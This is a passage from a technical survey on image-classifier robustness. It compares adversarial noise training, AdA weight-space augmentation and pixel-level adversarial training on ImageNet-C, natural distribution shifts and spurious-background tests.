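| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, the five strengths in ImageNet-C | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT without earlier generators | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |

ANT raised accuracy by 11.9 points without noticeably lowering clean accuracy. But training with Gaussian noise at the best strength raised it by 10.2 points, so the adversary added only 1.7. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, the adversary added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Models trained against generators with one, two, three or five layers scored between 46.6% and 47.2% on those corruptions, about the same as models trained with Gaussian noise. On the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, ANT and Gaussian noise both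 reached 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary training.

Much of the adversary's benefit may come from the variety of noise it produces. Without noise from earlier generators, ANT did slightly worse than training on Gaussian noise. Training on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions scored 51.1% overall and 47.3% with the noise corruptions excluded, almost the same as full ANT.

ANT also avoids most of the damage that ordinary adversarial training does in fog and at low contrast. With ANT, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% in fog and rose from 39% to 43% on the contrast corruption. The ready-made robust ResNet-50 lost 40 points in fog and 31 on contrast.

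The noise-trained networks in this comparison had up to 90 more epochs of training than the ordinary ResNet-50. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, included the missing control for extra training when they applied ANT to DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They used an L2 size of 80 and kept the usual strong augmentation.

| Training of DeiT-S | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noises | ImageNet-3DCC |
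| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 79.8% | 57.2% | 57.1% | 57.6% |
| Further ordinary training | 81.3% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| ANT | 80.3% | 62.5% | 60.7% | 61.1% |

Extra training alone accounts for about half of the gain from adversarial noise training (ANT) on non-noise corruptions. ANT still adds about two points on these corruptions and on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for a scene's 3D shape.

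The placement of the noise mattered too. When Tian and colleagues added noise to half the patches in every image, instead of to half the images, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 59.4%, barely better than with additional ordinary training. They suggest that the transformer relied on the clean patches.

### Corrupting an image through a network's weights

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, start with a pretrained network that takes an image and returns an image, such as EDSR, which normally increases resolution. With slightly altered weights, the network returns a corrupted version. AdA looks for the alteration that most confuses the classifier:

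$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i\frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2}\le\nu$$

Here $c$ is the image-to-image network, $\phi_i$ contains the weights of its layer $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the change to them. The limit $\nu$ is 0.015, so if the weights of a layer have norm 20, the adversary can change them by at most 0.3 in norm. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a tiny change to them can shift the colour of whole regions.

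For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random change to the weights within the limit.
2. Move the weights in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and shrink the change in any layer that exceeds its limit. Repeat this ten times on CIFAR-10 or three times on ImageNet.
3. Pass the image through the altered network.
4. Compare the result with the original using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure based on local brightness, contrast and structure. If the two differ too much, blend them until the difference is acceptable.

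The last step is necessary because a small change in weights can occasionally ruin an image. The classifier then trains only on the corrupted versions.

### AdA on CIFAR-10-C

Calian and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AdA and with ordinary adversarial training at the perturbation budgets usual in security work. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Three noises | Other twelve | Fog | Contrast | All fifteen |
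| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 57.1% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 86.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% | 59.9% | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 66.1% | 55.2% | 82.6% |
| AdA with EDSR | 93.4% | 73.2% | 87.4% | 88.2% | 85.1% | 84.5% |

AdA improved accuracy on fog and contrast, where both kinds of pixel-level training lowered it. It helped less with noise. Training against a worst-case attack therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on fog, and which corruptions improve depends heavily on the type of change the attacker can make.

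AdA's overall advantage over adversarial training is less certain, because the adversarially trained networks it was compared with didn't use small radii. Kireev and colleagues' smaller ResNet-18 scored 83.4% with an L2 radius of 0.1, only about a point below AdA. The 13.9-point gain over ordinary training also looks inflated, because the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 91.2% is low. The same network reached 96.2% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat minima.

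The choice of image-to-image network mattered more than the exact radius. With a compressive autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, AdA scored only 70.9% on corrupted images and 75.2% on clean ones. Calian and colleagues suspect that this network blurs away detail that matters in images as small as 32 by 32 pixels.

Random changes to the weights within the same limit scored 71.7%, so the search for harmful changes is essential at this size. But much larger random changes work without a search. DeepAugment passes images through similar networks whose weights have been randomly altered, for example by negating or zeroing them, and scored 88.1%, better than AdA alone.

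Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave 92.0% accuracy, and adding AdA gave 92.2%, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Varying AdA's radius from half to one and a half times its usual value gave accuracies from 91.6% to 92.2% with no clear trend, and four of the five radii did no better than the combination without AdA.

### Larger gains on ImageNet-C, mostly from two corruptions

On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues used four image-to-image networks, each for a quarter of the images. To save computation, they trained the ResNet-50 on 128 by 128 images but tested it at 224 by 224.

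| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 82.40 | 18.0% |
| AdA | 73.2% | 75.03 | 24.4% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 71.6% | 70.05 | 22.3% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 69.3% | 62.90 | 27.8% |

Adding AdA to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the mCE by 7 points and raised accuracy on renditions by 5.5 points. Nearly three quarters of the fall in average error on ImageNet-C came from pixelation and JPEG compression. The average error over the other thirteen corruptions fell by only 1.6 points. AugMix and DeepAugment had raised the error on JPEG images from 56% to 72%, so part of the improvement from AdA came from reversing that increase.

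The low training resolution may have contributed to the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment has a published mCE of 53.6, which is better than any result in the table. AdA's benefit might therefore be smaller in a network trained at the usual resolution.

### When training on corruptions should work

Calian and colleagues also give conditions under which AdA should succeed. They assume that some classifier in the family being trained labels every image correctly, that the training corruptions include every kind in the test, that none of them changes an image's true label, and that the adversary always finds the worst corruption.

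The perfect classifier then has zero worst-case error, so with enough data, training produces a classifier whose worst-case error approaches zero. The training set includes every test corruption, so the classifier's error on the test corruptions approaches zero too. A similar argument works for DeepAugment, which averages over random corruptions instead of searching for the worst one.

Real training corruptions won't cover everything, and some images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a slight corruption changes their label. If a share $\gamma$ of images is too close to the boundary and the training set covers a share $q$ of test corruptions, the error with unlimited data is at most

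$$\gamma+(1-q)$$

For example, if 2% of images are too close and 90% of corruptions are covered, the bound is 12%. This argument does not use the size of a perturbation in pixels. A larger budget helps if it covers more of the test corruptions and hurts if it starts to change labels.

To check whether AdA's training could cover the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the researchers adjusted EDSR's weights to imitate each one. The imitations had an average SSIM of 0.91 with the real corruptions, where 1 is a perfect match, but they were poor for snow and brightness changes. The test penalised large weight changes but didn't enforce AdA's limit on them, so it doesn't show that training covered these corruptions. AdA still roughly halved the error on snow, so coverage isn't strictly necessary in practice.

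### Resemblance to the test corruptions

The theory assumes that training corruptions include the test ones, an overlap that the benchmark is supposed to exclude. Kireev and colleagues left noise-trained networks out of their ranking for that reason. Rusak and colleagues answer the same objection in several ways:

- They report results without the noise corruptions, where ANT still gains 5.4 points over the ordinary network.
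- They trained a network on speckle noise, which isn't one of the fifteen, and it scored 46.4% on ImageNet-C.
- They built a version of ANT with one layer of 3 by 3 convolutions, whose noise forms small clumps unlike the noise in the test. It scored 50.4%.
- They point out that other methods overlap with the test too. For example, AugMix's posterise operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

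The 3 by 3 version is a weak answer. It reached about 64% on the noise corruptions, almost as high as the original ANT, so training on clumped noise still prepares a model well for them. On the other corruptions it scored 47.0%, no better than training with Gaussian noise.

The Gaussian results answer the objection better. Training at the five strengths used in ImageNet-C gave 65% on the noise corruptions, compared with 58% for the single, stronger setting. But the stronger setting, which exceeds any Gaussian noise in the test, did 1.9 points better on the other corruptions. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) similarly reports the highest accuracy when the corruption level in training was about the same as in the test. Matching the test thus improves the noise scores, but it can't explain why stronger noise helped more with other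 corruptions.

Training and test corruptions can also resemble each other without sharing a name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this. They described each transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer, and defined the distance from an augmentation method to a corruption as

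$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert_2$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's transformations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. They used the nearest sample instead of the average because a few similar training images can be enough. In 512 combinations of simple augmentations on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for twelve of the fifteen corruptions.

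Mintun and colleagues then built a test set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 3 by 3 version of ANT reduced the error by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.8 on the new set. AugMix kept more of its benefit, reducing the error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new set.

Most of ANT's remaining gain came from one new corruption that is a kind of noise. Without it, the average gain was 0.6 points, and ANT was worse than ordinary training on six of the other nine corruptions. The ANT network came from its developers and was trained with different settings from the ordinarily trained network, so small differences aren't meaningful. Still, the result is strong evidence that ANT's benefit doesn't extend to every kind of corruption.

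AdA's wider range of changes might carry over better, but Calian and colleagues didn't use this test set. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) later reported results on both the standard and the dissimilar corruptions for models trained on images that combine synthetic data with style transfer.

### Size, structure and cost

The table compares the two methods with a pixel attack on a 224 by 224 image. For AdA it gives the version with EDSR.

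| | Pixel attack, 4/255 | ANT | AdA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the adversary chooses | 150,528 pixel changes | 983 generator weights | about 1.37 million network weights |
| New choice for every image | yes | no | yes |
| Limit | L2 size at most 6.1 | L2 size exactly 135 | 1.5% of each layer's weights, and SSIM |
| Networks used in each attack step | classifier | classifier and small generator | classifier and image-to-image network |

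These experiments support the argument that the structure of a perturbation matters more than its norm. ANT's noise has a far larger norm than any perturbation within a security budget, yet it improves accuracy on corrupted images. When Rusak and colleagues let neighbouring pixels in ANT's noise vary together, they had to reduce its L2 norm from 135 to 70 to keep the training loss about the same. The number of values the adversary controls isn't decisive either, since AdA's adversary controls more than a pixel attacker does.

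L2 size is also a poor guide to how hard a perturbation is for the network. ANT's noise has about eight times the L2 size of the learned noise that typically fools an ordinary ResNet-50. A radius of 4/255 is about sixteen times the L-infinity radius at which a pixel attack made such a network fail on most images. The pixel attack may therefore have the larger budget relative to what an ordinary network can withstand.

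The search over Gaussian noise strengths shows that size still matters once the structure is fixed. The structure of the noise may not explain all of ANT's benefit, because ANT keeps half of each batch clean and Rusak and colleagues didn't report a version without clean images. AdA uses no clean images, so it is better evidence that a structured attack can help without them.

ANT takes much less compute than AdA. In Tian and colleagues' version, the generator takes one step for each update of the classifier. AdA makes several passes through two networks for every image and stores a separate set of weight changes for each image. Calian and colleagues could therefore process only one ImageNet image at a time on each processor. DeepAugment needs a single pass per image, and researchers can run it once before training starts.

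Much of the later work also avoids an inner attack. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists methods that mix image operations, styles or frequencies. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) instead chooses what to alter by estimating which parts of an image drive the model's prediction. With a CLIP transformer on ImageNet-100, its method raised accuracy from 72.8% to 76.7% under Gaussian noise and from 84.8% to 87.3% under contrast changes. Clean accuracy rose by a similar 3.2 points, so the method seems to add little effective robustness.

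## New photographs, video frames and misleading backgrounds

Most of the gains described so far are on images that software has blurred, recoloured or covered in noise. A classifier in use encounters other changes, such as unfamiliar rooms, odd viewpoints and different cameras. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to changes like these. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. The models included 78 ordinary ones and 86 trained or built for robustness.

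### Effective and relative robustness

To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues plotted the ordinary models' accuracy on each shifted test set against their accuracy on the standard one. On the logit scale, where an accuracy $x$ becomes $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives the accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect on shifted images from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that expectation:

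$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one.

Suppose model A scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that the line predicts shifted accuracy by subtracting 0.6 from the logit of standard accuracy. An ordinary model as accurate as A on standard images would score 68.7% on the shifted ones, and one as accurate as B would score 83.2%. A's effective robustness is therefore +6.3 points and B's is −7.2 points, even though B labels more of the shifted images correctly.

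For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is a network trained with some method and $f$ is the same network trained without it. If A is the network we get by applying adversarial training to B, $\tau$ is −1 point, so the training lowered accuracy on shifted images. A useful method should improve both measures.

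### Newly collected photographs

The line fits the ordinary models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2's new photographs. The table shows an ordinary ResNet-50 and four adversarially trained networks. The last two come from the groups whose robust models lost ten points on ImageNet-C when Rusak and colleagues tested them. The final column is an average over 38 corruption settings.

| Network | ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | Corrupted images |
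| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 | 32.4% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 by Shafahi and colleagues | 60.5% | 0.0 | 29.4% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | 65.3% | +0.4 | 38.0% |

On new photographs, the adversarially trained networks do about as well as ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. With 10,000 test photographs, sampling error is about half a point, so most of the differences are indistinguishable from zero. The 8/255 network may have a small real advantage, but the trend for ordinary networks is less certain at 48% accuracy, where those networks are old, very small or trained on a fraction of ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks all do much worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, because their ImageNet accuracy is 11 to 28 points lower.

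AdvProp networks keep their clean accuracy, but they don't gain much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 either. Effective robustness is between 0.1 and 0.6 points higher with AdvProp than with AutoAugment alone for EfficientNets B3 to B7, and slightly lower for B1 and B2.

Artistic renditions are the main exception. One network with denoising layers, trained on PGD examples, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7, which means it was more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart despite its lower clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer also gained about eight points on renditions after training only on adversarial images. The denoising layers could account for part of the first result, but the transformer had no such layers.

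### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarially trained networks also did well on a test of consistency across video frames. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Taori and colleagues measured standard accuracy on one frame from each group, the anchor. For shifted accuracy, they counted a prediction as correct only if the network correctly labelled the anchor and all of its neighbours, of which there were up to 20. This tests the worst case over small changes, so it resembles an adversarial attack more than fog does.

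The average effective robustness of adversarially trained models was 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But average relative robustness, which they give for ResNet-50s, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The definitions show how both can be true:

$$\tau(f')=\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big]+\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the expected loss from getting fewer anchor frames right, and the second is the gain from more stable predictions. Among the ResNet-50s alone, average effective robustness was 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies close to the trend, the loss from lower anchor accuracy must have been about 13 points, and the gain from stability only about 4. On YTBB-Robust the loss was about 4.6 points and the gain 3.9.

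A smaller budget might give a better balance, because it lowers clean accuracy much less. All the adversarially trained ResNet-50s in this collection used security budgets, so we can't tell from these results whether it would.

Training on random noise improved both measures in one case. On YTBB-Robust's anchor frames, with ImageNet as the standard test, a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise had an effective robustness of 3.6 points and a relative robustness of 4.0 points. A network adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations had a higher effective robustness, 6.4 points, but most of the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the ordinary one. The trend fits this test set less closely than the others, and the noise-trained network didn't show a consistent benefit elsewhere.

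### How well synthetic tests predict natural ones

Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic tests and effective robustness on natural ones. They left out the ordinary models, which define the trend. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic test predicts the natural one perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

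| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with PGD attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

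Resistance to attack correlates positively with stability across neighbouring frames but has almost no relationship with accuracy on new photographs. The adversarially trained models largely account for the high correlations in the last two rows. They probably also explain the correlation of about −0.6 between effective robustness in fog and stability across frames, since they are stable across frames but do badly in fog.

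The correlations don't show that improving one kind of robustness would improve the other. Effective robustness on brightness changes and blur had some of the highest correlations with effective robustness on new photographs. But networks that Taori and colleagues trained directly on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on the photographs.

In Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, a ResNet-50 trained with a combination of adversarial attacks and Gaussian noise handled synthetic changes better than natural ones. Under noise, blur and other artificial changes, it kept 65% of its ImageNet accuracy, nearly as much as the 68% kept by a large CLIP transformer. On natural shifts it kept 39%, close to an ordinary ResNet-34's 42%, while CLIP kept 94%. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was only 44% to begin with.

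### Training data and model size

Taori and colleagues also found that only training on much more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural test sets, which fits CLIP's advantage on natural shifts. Even that was unreliable. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the trend, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

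Effective robustness becomes harder to interpret when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the standard test used YFCC images. Each group had low accuracy on the other group's data, so the trend predicted low accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and the group's actual accuracy tended to exceed that prediction.

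Their correction predicts shifted accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each source of training data:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two standard accuracies, and a regression over many models supplies the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$. Shi and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images in the CIFAR-10 classes. Judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points there. With both standard tests it was 0.56 points. The apparent advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank under the correction. The correction matters less for comparing an adversarially trained ImageNet network with an ordinary one, because both learned from the same photographs.

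More recent evidence also favours scale, but doesn't compare it directly with adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the share of images that a model labelled correctly before a change but incorrectly after it, averaged over six kinds of change. These included ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, random perturbations and geometric patterns laid over the image, but no gradient attacks.

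A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a 3.2-point lower failure rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point lower rate. The fitted line for data falls from a failure rate of about 36% at the smallest training set to 23% at the largest. Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so each slope includes some of the other factor's effect. Data quality mattered too, since DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, even though some of its closest competitors had trained on about 155 times as much data.

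Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on images overlaid with geometric patterns. They call these images adversarial examples, although the images are not norm-bounded attacks. The networks became more robust to new arrangements of the patterns but not to new colours. Comparing the effects of scale and adversarial training would require training the same model on the same web-scale data with and without attacks.

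### How adversarial training can favour spurious features

New photographs can also break associations that held in the training data. If most training pictures of camels show sand, a network may use the sand to recognise the camel and fail when the camel stands on grass. The sand is a spurious feature, and the camel's shape is a core feature. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features.

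Their theory uses linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The target is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle+W$, where $W$ is random noise and the true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero on every spurious feature. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but contain no further information about $Y$, so ordinary training with enough data ignores them.

An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ in norm $p$ can increase the absolute error of any prediction by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$. Adversarial training therefore minimises

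$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2\Big]=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack. The right-hand side follows because the errors are Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable's average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Training can lower this loss by predicting more accurately or by making $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ smaller, and spurious features help with the second.

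How much they help depends on the norm. In a made-up example, a spurious feature exactly copies the one core feature in the training data. The table shows $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, the damage per unit of attack budget, for three sets of weights that all make the same predictions.

| Weights on core and spurious features | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
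| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0 and 1/3, if the spurious feature is three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An L1 or L2 attacker has to divide a fixed budget among the features, so spreading the weights across them reduces the damage. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weights doesn't help when the two features have the same scale. If the spurious feature varies over a larger range, the network can use it with a smaller weight, and using it then helps against L-infinity attacks too.

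In real data the copy is imperfect, so using the spurious feature lowers accuracy somewhat. Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with the budget. Under L-infinity attacks, it stayed at zero until they increased the scale of those features. When they changed the correlations between training and test, models that could use all five features were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the two core features.

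### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 publicly available ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, adversarially trained on ImageNet at five L2 and five L-infinity radii. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 75.8%. The next table gives the accuracy of its adversarially trained versions.

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | L-infinity radius | Clean accuracy |
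| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

They first compared accuracy on ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects against random backgrounds, with accuracy on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the background in place. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was roughly constant across the networks, while the same ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They attribute the difference to spurious features.

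This comparison has three weaknesses. Ordinary networks with lower ImageNet accuracy also tend to keep a smaller share of that accuracy on natural shifts. In Feuer and colleagues' results, AlexNet keeps 32% and ResNet-34 keeps 42%. A falling ratio on ObjectNet could therefore reflect only lower clean accuracy. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds. Finally, the ImageNet-C average included noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out weather corruptions. These include fog, one of the two corruptions on which adversarially trained networks do worst.

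Tests that change only the background are better evidence. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. The background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses between the first version and the second, where the background no longer matches the object.

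Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. A ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Waterbirds gave a similar result. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land and water, with 95% of training birds on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on clean Waterbirds images. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when bird and background didn't match. On both datasets, the loss generally grew with the radius.

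In a third test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the drops in accuracy. As the L2 radius increased, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. L-infinity training had the same effect on RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, but not on the full set of ImageNet classes. They suggest that backgrounds are a weaker cue when a network must distinguish a thousand classes, many of which share similar surroundings. This would fit their condition on scale, but they didn't measure the scale of any feature in these images.

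They also tested whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained ResNet-18s without adversarial training. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same link. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, about 64/255, so an attacker with a typical budget couldn't remove it.

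The results for L2 training are fairly consistent and also hold for several other architectures. The L-infinity results are mixed. Some networks trained with L-infinity perturbations relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge their theory can't explain. In their model, ordinary training already puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training can't reduce it.

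### When L-infinity perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a model in which ordinary training uses the spurious feature, so adversarial training can either increase or reduce reliance on it. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian, with mean $\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The sign in front of $\mu_n$ always matches the label for the core feature. For the spurious feature, it matches in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and is opposite in the rest.

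The separability of a feature is $m_n=\mu_n^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$, which grows as its two clusters move apart relative to their spread. If the core feature is a single number with variance 1, a mean of 1 gives a separability of 1, and the feature alone predicts 84% of labels correctly. A mean of 2 gives a separability of 4 and 98% accuracy.

In ordinary adversarial training the attack changes with every update, which makes the final classifier hard to calculate. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure:

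1. Fit the best linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Attack every training example once, in one step, using that classifier.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the attacked examples.
4. Test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

If the second classifier is more accurate on the balanced test, the attack has made training more robust to the shift. With one number per feature, both of variance 1, the second classifier's weights after an L-infinity attack are proportional to

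$$\big(\mu_1-\varepsilon,\;\; c\,\mu_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

where feature 1 is the core feature and feature 2 the spurious one. The factor $c$ depends on the strength of the correlation and on both separabilities, and it has to be found numerically.

The following numbers are an original illustration of the procedure. The L-infinity budget is 0.1, and the L2 budget is $0.1\sqrt2$, so that both attacks have the same L2 size. The last three columns give accuracy on the balanced test.

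| Spurious feature agrees in training | Core and spurious means | Clean training | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 and 1 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| 95% | 2 and 1 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 95% | 1 and 2 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

In the first row, the spurious feature points the right way in 70% of examples and the wrong way in 30%, so its average signal is 0.4. The L-infinity attack lowers both signals by 0.1, which removes a tenth of the core signal but a quarter of the spurious one. The second classifier therefore relies less on the spurious feature. The L2 attack concentrates on the feature with the larger weight. It removes about 14% of the core signal and 7% of the spurious one, which increases reliance on the spurious feature.

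In the last row, the spurious feature has an average signal of 1.8 and the core feature 1. An L-infinity attack therefore removes a larger share of the core feature's signal, and accuracy falls by five points. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' condition that L-infinity training increases reliance on a spurious feature when its scale is larger than the core feature's. It also resembles the soft-thresholding rule in the earlier model with strong and weak features.

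Wang and colleagues mapped these effects over a range of means and correlations. When the correlation was moderate, L-infinity perturbations improved balanced accuracy across a broad range of separabilities. When the correlation was severe, they helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. L2 perturbations generally reduced balanced accuracy. The theoretical maps use a budget of 0.01, a tenth of the one in the table, so the changes in accuracy are small.

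They then checked the calculations by training linear classifiers on synthetic two-dimensional Gaussian data, first with the two-stage procedure and then with a new attack at every training step. Both produced roughly the pattern the theory predicted. The two-stage procedure therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for adversarial training on such data.

In this data, the classifier receives the core and spurious features as two separate numbers, and the attacker changes those numbers directly. In a photograph, the attacker changes pixels, which alters the features a deep network computes from them. This difference matters for the result because an L-infinity limit on the pixels doesn't limit every feature equally. The attack might damage the core features more than the spurious ones, or the reverse.

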